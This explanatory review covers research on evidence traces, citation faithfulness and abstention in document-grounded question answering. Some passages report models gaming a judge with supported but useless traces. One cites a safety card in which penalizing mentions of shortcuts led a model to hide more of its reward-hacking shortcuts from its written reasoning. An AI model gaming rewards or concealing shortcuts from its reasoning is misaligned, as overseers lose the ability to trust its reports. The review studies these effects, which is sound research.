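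Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without the judge's reward for faithfulness in each of the four formats that include reasoning. The reward improved results in all twelve combinations of format and dataset, raising correct answers by an average of 1.75 points and passing traces by 1.89. It also increased training time by 23%.

The twelve accuracy gains all lie between 1.57 and 2.02 points, which is surprisingly uniform given how much scores can vary with the random seed. Repeating the training runs would make the result more convincing. Most of the improvement came from the other rewards. In the full format, they raised the share of passing traces from 72.9% to 90.5%, and the judge's reward raised it further to 92.3%.

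The effect of written reasoning is easier to isolate in another pair of 7B models. Both received rewards only for format and the answer, but only one wrote its reasoning first. That model's accuracy was 13.3 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1.1 points higher on HotpotQA and 3.7 points lower on MuSiQue, so the written steps apparently helped substantially on only one of the three datasets.

### Passing traces with wrong answers

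With two of the shorter formats, the 0.5B model's traces passed the judge 84% to 92% of the time, but it got 0% of the answers exactly right on every dataset. When trained to give only answers, the same model got 32.4% right on average. A trace can be supported and consistent without being useful, so the model may have learned to make safe statements that didn't answer the question. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw similar behavior when they rewarded individual claims.

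By contrast, when its format had no document list, the 3B model got 46.6% of answers right, but only 11.8% of its traces passed, probably because most of its outputs broke the format.

Liu and colleagues also tested the 7B model on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that it hadn't trained on. With CRAFT training, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.5%, and the share of passing traces rose from 19.0% to 48.7%. But at least 14.7% of questions still got a right answer with a trace that failed.

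Using the same judge for training and evaluation is also a problem, because the model may learn to write whatever that judge approves. Two people therefore reviewed 500 MuSiQue traces, and the judge agreed with them on 93.0% of the checks. But the judge approved 25 of the 108 traces (23%) in which the reviewers found unsupported claims.

None of CRAFT's rewards encourages abstention, and none of its tests measured it.

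### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and influenced it. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*. The result looks identical to an answer that came from the document. Even so, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume, without checking, that cited documents influenced the answer.

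Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by adding short phrases from an answer to another document and asking the question again. They reasoned that a few words without context shouldn't lead a model to cite that document. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering from documents. It selects relevant documents before it answers, somewhat like the first step of an evidence trace.

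When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also tested the same context without the planted words, a control that this experiment lacked. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. By a loose count, Qwen2.5 7B cited these documents 79% to 90% of the time after they were altered, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

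Their main test avoids this problem by adding four words to a passage that the model had received but not cited. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

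Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers. These are the percentages of citations that moved to the altered passage:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
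| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Across the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, the original model moved 145 of 1,123 citations, or 13%. No agent did detectably better than the original model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they were trained to search.

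Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to use the passages, since that passage now contains the words of the claim. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the result. The test also tracks only which passage the model cites, so Heath Ledger's name could have come from the right article even in the run where the model cited the cartoon.

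In these answers, the model adds the citation at the end of each sentence, after it has written the claim. In an evidence trace, the model writes the quotation first, so the quotation could affect the answer.

### Changing the steps

To find out whether a step does affect the answer, researchers can change it and let the model continue. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect as

> effect of a step = log P(answer | question, original trace) − log P(answer | question, changed trace)

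Suppose a model gives the answer "1887" a probability of 0.9 after its original trace. If changing the year quoted in the trace lowers the probability to 0.3, the effect is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If the probability stays at 0.9, the effect is zero. The method then fine-tunes the model to make these effects larger.

Other tests make bigger changes to the reasoning or look for a particular answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces all of the reasoning with an ellipsis, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changes steps so that a specific new answer should follow. Looking for that answer is a stricter test than looking for any change, because damaged text can change a model's answer even if the model wasn't relying on the damaged step.

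A model can respond to a changed step in several ways. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates them with an arithmetic problem, but they also apply to the town hall example. If the trace now gives the year as 1902 while the document still has 1887, the model might answer "1887" without correcting the error, correct the error before answering, or carry it forward and answer "1902".

Only the last response shows that the trace determined the answer, but it is also the only wrong one. A model that always followed its trace would repeat every mistake in it, so a strong causal link between trace and answer isn't always desirable when the model can still check the documents.

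An experiment on film reviews suggests this trade-off. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 reviews as positive or negative. Prompting it to go through the indicators of sentiment one by one raised the measured necessity of its steps from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking it to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps but barely changed their measured necessity (15.4%, compared with 14.1%).

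*CASE* (2026) uses fine-tuning to make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning and less directly on the prompt. This might stop the model from answering out of habit. But in document-grounded question answering, the prompt also contains the documents, so the model could become less likely to catch an error in its reasoning.

These methods target reasoning in general, and the findings on traces that work through evidence are less direct. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, small models trained on deliberately wrong traces still found right answers. In one ablation of GRACE, the quotations got much worse but accuracy hardly changed. Mishra and colleagues found that supplying correct document notes barely affected whether the model abstained. These results suggest that answers depend less on the written evidence than its placement before the answer implies.

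A direct test would be to change "insufficient" to "sufficient" in the model's trace for an unanswerable question and see whether the model then answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test CRAFT this way.

### Checking an answer without knowing its cause

A trace can still help someone check an answer. If the model quotes one sentence that places the children's books in the town hall and another that says the hall opened in 1887, a reader can find both sentences and confirm that the year follows from them. The documents then support the answer, however the model reached it. A program can check exact quotations against the documents. Developers can also use visible mistakes, such as the claim that Aaron Spelling was English, to decide where to look for the fault.

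But a plausible trace can omit evidence that would change the answer. Suppose another document reports that the children's books have since moved from the town hall to the school. A model that overlooked it could write the same trace, with two accurate quotations and a valid conclusion, and the answer would be wrong. The reader would have to look beyond the quoted passages to discover this. False abstentions are hard to catch for the same reason, because no quotation can prove that the evidence is insufficient.

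Readers can also trust a trace too much. Someone who followed the citation to the Batman cartoon would find the words "Heath Ledger plays the" and might stop checking. An automated judge doesn't remove this risk, since CRAFT's judge approved almost a quarter of the traces in which people found unsupported claims.

Training on the content of traces could make them less reliable as a record of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

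Rewarding good traces differs from penalizing bad ones, but both influence what the model writes. A model could learn to write traces that score well with a judge without changing how it finds answers. CRAFT's judge reward also raised accuracy slightly, so it probably did more than change the wording. Evaluating the traces with a different judge would help distinguish better use of evidence from writing that suits the training judge.

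## Why do many reasoning models abstain less, and does that contradict these results?

Reasoning models often abstain less than the instruction-tuned models they came from, whereas some evidence-trace methods have improved abstention. Both kinds of training teach a model to write out steps before it answers, but their results probably differ mostly because of the questions they use. Most reasoning training uses problems that have answers, while the evidence-trace methods that improved abstention also trained on questions the model should decline. No experiment has tested this whole explanation.

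### A drop of 24 points

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or leave out necessary information. Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a test sample. Hedged answers and requests for clarification count as abstentions.

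The main comparison pairs two reasoning models with the models they came from (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate and lowered abstention by 20 points in one and 28 in the other. Most models in the benchmark rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the instruction-tuned models weren't simply declining everything.

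The setup may exaggerate the drop in abstention. After the reasoning models finished their traces, the researchers added the words "Final Answer" to make them conclude. This cue could push a model toward answering, and the instruction-tuned models didn't get it.

But the cue can't be the whole explanation. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and let the models write freely. Overall, the instruction-tuned models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reasoning models did worse.

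*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which shares its base model. R1 abstained less than V3 on all three tests, by 6 to 22 points.

*AbstentionBench* also varied how long the models could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a larger token budget, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 did not show this pattern. On science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two mathematics sets, changing the effort level changed abstention by at most 3 percentage points.

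### Few of the questions come with documents

The 20 datasets divide into 30 subsets, and only three of them closely resemble document-grounded question answering:

| Kind of question | Subsets | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to read | MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0 | Passages or a scientific paper that may lack the answer |
| A few supplied facts | ALCUNA, BBQ, WorldSense, Disambiguate | A short description that may not settle the question |
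| Missing conditions | MediQ and four mathematics and science sets | A problem without some of the facts it depends on |
| No context needed | The other 18 | Only a question, such as one about the future |

The published averages mix all four kinds, so the drop on questions with documents could be larger or smaller than 24 points. The benchmark has separate results for mathematics and science problems with missing conditions, and abstention fell on those. These problems are fairly similar to the Harrow Street question about the reopening date, since one missing fact makes the question unanswerable. But they give the model no passage to search, so a method that teaches it to quote passages might not help.

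### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model could fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that information is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found many cases of the second kind. They gave five reasoning models (7 to 14 billion parameters) mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key condition. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

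The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, even after writing that the problem might lack information.

The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer to see what the models had recognized. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. The researchers also asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained it correctly. This second test is weaker evidence because the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

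The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could tell the two kinds apart with more than 80% accuracy in most of the models. They then used it to monitor the reasoning and steer the model toward abstaining when the activations suggested a flawed problem:

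| Model | Abstained: normal | Abstained: with monitoring | Answerable, correct: normal | Answerable, correct: with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points without further training of the models themselves, and accuracy on answerable problems barely changed. The models therefore already had much of the ability to recognize a flawed problem.

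A model that writes "the notice gives no date" in its evidence trace may still answer the question. It also has to learn to abstain after writing such a statement. Trace fine-tuning can teach this directly, because its unanswerable examples pair these statements with abstentions.

### Is long reasoning to blame?

Tsvilodub and colleagues suspected that reasoning leads models to answer questions on which they would otherwise abstain. The 83 people in their experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although they usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning trace.

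Their reward, called SURE, penalizes whatever the model writes after that point:

> r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

A proper abstention counts as correct. If a trace has n = 40 sentences, first mentions the missing reopening date in sentence k = 10, and ends in an abstention, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. Stopping after 12 sentences would raise it to 0.92. A model could also earn more by waiting until the last sentence to mention the missing date, but in training the traces mostly got shorter instead.

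The researchers trained three 4B models and one 8B model on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions. They compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with a reward that also penalized length:

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
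| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 |
| Correctness and length | 243 | 275 | −9 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 |

All three rewards improved abstention. (The abstract gives SURE's average gain as 14.7%, while the results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 points.) Models trained with the correctness-only reward learned to abstain more while reasoning at almost the same length as before, so long reasoning doesn't by itself prevent abstention. The new training examples are a better explanation of the improvement than shorter reasoning. SURE's main advantage is shortening the reasoning without losing much accuracy.

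The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, and every prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The gains could be smaller on unfamiliar questions without that warning.

### What each stage of Abstain-R1 added

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. First, they fine-tuned it on 4,600 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3 generated, mostly for questions from *AbstentionBench*'s datasets. When a question was unanswerable, the target response ended with "I don't know" and a statement of what was missing. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

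An output in the right format earns 1 point, and the rest of the reward depends on the question:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention, wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| Abstention, correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability u, and would get it right with probability p if it is answerable. If abstaining on an unanswerable question earns r, then abstaining pays better than answering when

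> u > (1 + p)/(1 + p + r)

With p = 0.6, the threshold is 62% if the model can explain what is missing (r = 1) and 84% if it can't (r = 0.3). A vague "I don't know" is therefore worthwhile only when the model is quite sure. Without the penalty for false abstentions, the threshold for a well-explained abstention would fall to 38%. When Liang and colleagues removed that penalty, false abstentions rose from 20.4% to 36.2%.

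These are the results on their main test, in percent. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the first and third columns:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false abstention | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained with correct explanation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 29.1 |
| Untuned, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 54.8 |
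| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 | 59.2 |
| Both stages | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| Trained without unanswerable examples | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces for both sets of questions | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 62.8 |

Fine-tuning on the written traces raised abstention from 9.4% to 51.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.1%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 65.1%, but with far fewer correct explanations. The traces therefore added little to the final abstention rate and mainly taught the model to say what was missing.

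The untuned model's 9.4% also understates its ability. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned version in balanced accuracy. Without the examples, it may have had no indication that the researchers wanted a particular form of "I don't know".

Despite being trained to reason, the model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions when its training included no unanswerable examples. It also answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, 10 points more than the full version, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy on those questions.

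Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives the best trade-off, but it ties in balanced accuracy with the last row, where the model imitated traces for the reinforcement learning problems as well. The imitation version abstains more on every kind of question, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter more.

Most of the main test comes from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. On two tests from other sources, the two-stage version raised abstention by about 10 points (30.0% to 40.1%, and 82.3% to 91.4%), compared with 59 points on the main test.

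### What searching changes

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched each unanswerable question, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", with a similar answerable one. The models answered once from memory and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches.

On average, searching raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that 7-point drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention fell by more than 30 points. Across the other eight models, average abstention fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

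Xie and colleagues also say that reasoning makes the problem worse, but their evidence is weak. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. With search, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained on 51.2% of unanswerable questions and the instruction-tuned version on 52.5%. Without search, the reasoning version abstained slightly more often.

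The content of the search results made a much larger difference. When every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models found indicated this. For example, a library notice rarely mentions that the reopening date is undecided, so a model that relies on a document to state this will usually fail to recognize that the question has no answer.

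Prompting raised abstention by more than searching had lowered it. Asking the models to first assess whether a question was answerable raised abstention from 50.2% to 61.5%, and showing them examples of abstention raised it to 63.4%. Each method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

The proposed reconciliation is that ordinary reasoning training rewards answering because its problems always have answers, and that evidence-trace training avoids this by including unanswerable examples and having the model decide whether the evidence is sufficient to answer.

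There is good evidence that training on unanswerable examples helps models abstain. Removing them almost eliminated abstention in Abstain-R1, and adding them improved abstention in Tsvilodub and colleagues' models even when the reward covered only correctness. But one of Zhang, Fan and colleagues' search agents almost never abstained despite training on them.

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, but it doesn't fully explain why many reasoning models abstain less. Both reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*'s main comparison learned by imitating written traces, without any reward. They may have learned to guess from traces that nearly always end in an answer. The benchmark could measure the effect of the reward stage separately in Tülu 3, where that stage lowered average abstention by only 2 points in the 8B model and 1 point in the 70B model.

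The evidence is weakest for the sufficiency decision. None of these experiments compared models trained on the same unanswerable examples with and without that step. Prompting for a similar judgment helped in Xie and colleagues' test, but examples of abstention helped slightly more. Liu and colleagues' models often identified the problem but still answered. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, answer-only training that included abstentions produced most of the gain in refusal F1.

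The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Reasoning training can reduce abstention when none of the training examples require it, and evidence traces can add a smaller improvement once some examples do.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of the experiments with evidence traces used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than today's best. Scores for stronger models on supplied documents come from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a December 2025 benchmark from Google. Its grounding test measures whether responses stick to a supplied document, and a separate test measures knowledge from memory (both as percentages):

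| Model | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recalling facts from memory but lower on grounding its answers in documents. Reasoning models had some of the highest and lowest grounding scores. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, while o3 scored below it. The scores don't show how often a model abstained when a document lacked the answer, and they predate the current generation of models.

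For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures abstention on questions answered from memory. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. So of the 21% it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half instead of abstaining.

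Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time, the lowest rates on the leaderboard. Strong reasoning models can therefore abstain reliably, at least when they can't recall the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

Knowing the limits of one's memory is a different skill from noticing that a document lacks needed information. Joren and colleagues' experiment suggested this, since Gemma gave many more wrong answers when its documents were insufficient.

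## What happens when the documents themselves are wrong or misleading?

Checking whether the documents support an answer can reveal missing evidence, but not false evidence. If a document gives the wrong year for a town hall's opening, an answer with that year will pass the check because the document supports it.

Some definitions of good behavior don't cover wrong or misleading documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) requires a model to answer correctly when the context is sufficient and to abstain when it isn't. It has no separate category for a context that plainly supports a false answer.

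### One altered sentence in a trace

Suppose someone changes the opening year from 1887 to 1917 in the documents for the town hall question. Document 3 now reads: "The town hall opened in 1917. Its clock dates from 1902." A well-trained model might write this trace:

| Step | Model's output | Result of checking it against the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Documents 1 and 3 are relevant. | Correct |
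| Evidence | Document 1: "readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall". Document 3: "The town hall opened in 1917." | Both quotations are exact |
| Sufficiency | Sufficient. Document 1 identifies the building and Document 3 gives the year it opened. | Correct |
| Answer | 1917 | Supported, but false |

A reward or filter that compares the trace with the documents would accept every step. To catch the error, the model would have to recall the true year, find it in another document, or detect that the clock is 15 years older than the building. None of the four steps requires this. The conflict labels that Mishra and colleagues trained their models to write could help if a second document gave 1887, but not if Document 3 were the only source. In that case, a reader would have to look the year up elsewhere.

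### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the two problems directly. The August 2026 study took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA and gave each one up to four sets of passages:

| Condition | The five passages | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The correct evidence, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
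| Degraded | The correct evidence in three places, plus two related passages without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five related passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered passage, plus four related passages without the answer | Abstain |

For the misleading condition, a program replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong name, date or number. It found a clean replacement for only 532 of the 1,000 questions.

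The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all untuned. Every prompt told them to answer only from the context. One prompt added nothing else, another told them to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and a third also asked them to reason about whether it was sufficient. These are the average abstention rates, in percent. The last two rows are for checks that ask the question a second time:

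| Method | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 8.3 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 41.8 |
| Abstention prompt | 20.7 | 21.0 | 99.7 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning prompt | 21.5 | 24.0 | 100.0 | 62.2 |
| Compare with answer from memory | 66.6 | 67.1 | 99.9 | 86.7 |
| Look for passages that contradict memory | 45.3 | 58.7 | 99.8 | 86.0 |

With the basic prompt, 56.9% of the models' answers exactly matched the reference in the supportive condition and 54.9% in the degraded condition. In the misleading condition, with the abstention prompt, about 3% of answers were correct and 63% repeated the planted wrong answer.

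The averages understate the problem for simple questions. With the abstention prompt, the models answered 63% of the misleading Natural Questions items but only 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that a changed name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question and makes the error easier to notice. A simpler possible explanation is that the models abstained because half of the evidence was missing. HotpotQA questions come with two passages of evidence, and the misleading condition includes only one, in altered form.

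The models were also following their instructions when they answered, since they had been told to use only the context and it contained an answer. They could rarely have corrected the context from what they had learned in training, since they answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly without documents.

Setiawan concludes that chain-of-thought adds little, but this experiment doesn't test reasoning before answering, because the required output format put the reasoning after the decision and the answer, too late to affect either. A model that writes an evidence trace first might do better, although the town hall example suggests that checking whether the evidence is sufficient wouldn't be enough.

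In the two additional checks, the model also answers the question without documents. If it answers confidently from memory, one check makes it abstain when that answer differs from its answer with documents. The other makes it abstain when a separate model finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both checks made the models abstain much more often when passages were misleading. But with supportive passages, they also made the models abstain on 49.8% and 31.0%, respectively, of the questions they had answered correctly with the abstention prompt.

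Llama's poor memory caused most of that loss. When Setiawan replaced Llama's remembered answer with the correct one in the second check, the check rejected only 1.1% of such Natural Questions items, down from 30.5%. Llama still answered only 6.9% of the misleading items. A real system wouldn't have the correct answer, but a trusted second source could serve the same purpose.

### Which clues could give the altered passage away?

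Some of the replacements left clues in the text:

| Clue | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| A leftover surname | Don Shula passed a coaching record, and "Shula retired" | Linda Warren passed the record, and "Shula retired" |
| A leftover abbreviation | National Broadcasting Company (NBC) | Pakistan Navy (NBC) |
| The wrong kind of thing | Indonesia's opponent was the Dutch Empire | Indonesia's opponent was Samuel Adams Brewery |
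| None in the altered words | Mount Etna last erupted on 16 March 2017 | Mount Etna last erupted on 16 March 1997 |

Other alterations put events in an impossible order, such as a conviction before the alleged crime. A model could detect these by checking names, categories and dates against the rest of the passage. The Etna example requires outside knowledge, and comparing passages wouldn't help because the other four never contained the answer.

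In a manual review of 200 alterations, 59% read naturally and contained no clue, 28% were slightly awkward or left a clue, and 13% were plainly broken. Excluding the broken ones raised the average answer rate across all five methods only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%. One person assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Six kinds of flaw

Many real documents have flaws that a model can find by reading closely. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues edited answerable questions and their passages to introduce six kinds of flaw. These examples are invented:

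| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The documents describe two Harrow Street libraries, and the question doesn't specify which one. |
| Contradiction | One notice gives the closing date as 3 March and another as 5 March. |
| Missing information | The notice gives no reopening date. |
| False premise | The question asks why the library sold its children's books, but the notice shows that it still lends them. |
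| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for average weekly loans, but the documents cover only one week. |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks whether the town hall is prettier than the library. |

Each flaw has three levels of severity. The question is still answerable at the mildest level, but the model should refuse at the other two. It must also choose the right reason for refusing, so it gets no credit for choosing "information is missing" when the context is contradictory.

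With one passage per question, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%. With ten passages, it fell to 36.1%, and no model reached 50%:

| Model | Refusal accuracy with ten passages (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 45.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.1 |
| Nova Pro | 35.5 |
| Nova Premier | 27.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.8 |
| o4-mini | 26.2 |

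These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't measure how well current models do, and the pattern of errors is more informative. On single passages, GPT-4o correctly identified 98.2% of the missing-information cases but less than 52% of any other kind. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused 62.8% of those with mild, resolvable flaws. o4-mini answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused and refused 17.8% of those with mild flaws.

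Muhamed and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal can be trained. Their main evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models. At every size, versions with preference training refused more accurately than versions with supervised fine-tuning alone. The gain was largest at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy rose 3.4-fold, but the best preference-trained version still reached only 19.3%. The researchers compared existing models and didn't train one on their six flaws, so their results show that training can affect this ability but not how much it can improve it.

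Longer reasoning hardly helped. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to think improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

### From marshmallow moons to plausible errors

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier test with three kinds of context. Some lack the answer, some contain documents that disagree, and some are *counterfactual*, meaning they contradict common knowledge, for example by supporting the claim that wood is magnetic. In the counterfactual task, the model gets credit for giving the false answer because the prompt tells it to use only the context.

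GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a context, but when given a context that supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this as a failure to be faithful to the context. When documents disagreed, GPT-4 models reported the conflict about 89% of the time and Phi-3 models about 6%.

They also report that chain-of-thought helped with missing and conflicting evidence. However, their prompt asked for a brief answer before the reasoning, and they counted a response as correct if it mentioned "unknown" or "conflict" anywhere. Longer responses had more chances to include the right word, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning first helps either.

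In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions they could all answer from memory. The models mostly resisted *FaithEval*'s false claims. On the other tests, including a new set of plausible documents about health, economics and psychology, they adopted the false answer most of the time. Models that can reject the claim that a tree is magnetic may therefore still accept a wrong finding in a well-written article. Across all the tests, the models told the user about the conflict between the document and their own knowledge in only about a third of responses.

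### Follow, correct or report?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a document it has reason to doubt. For the altered town hall document, *FaithEval* would count "1917" as right and "1887" as wrong. Setiawan would count both as wrong, since only abstention is correct in the misleading condition. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) measures how often misleading passages cause a model to abandon an answer it remembered correctly, so it would count "1917" against a model that knew the true year.

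The best argument for following the document is that it may contain information the model lacks, such as prices or policies that changed after training. Following the document also makes sense for fiction, hypothetical questions and converting data into prose. For that last task, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) instructs models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, even if it looks false. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to stay faithful to the context, and tests them partly on *FaithEval*'s counterfactual questions.

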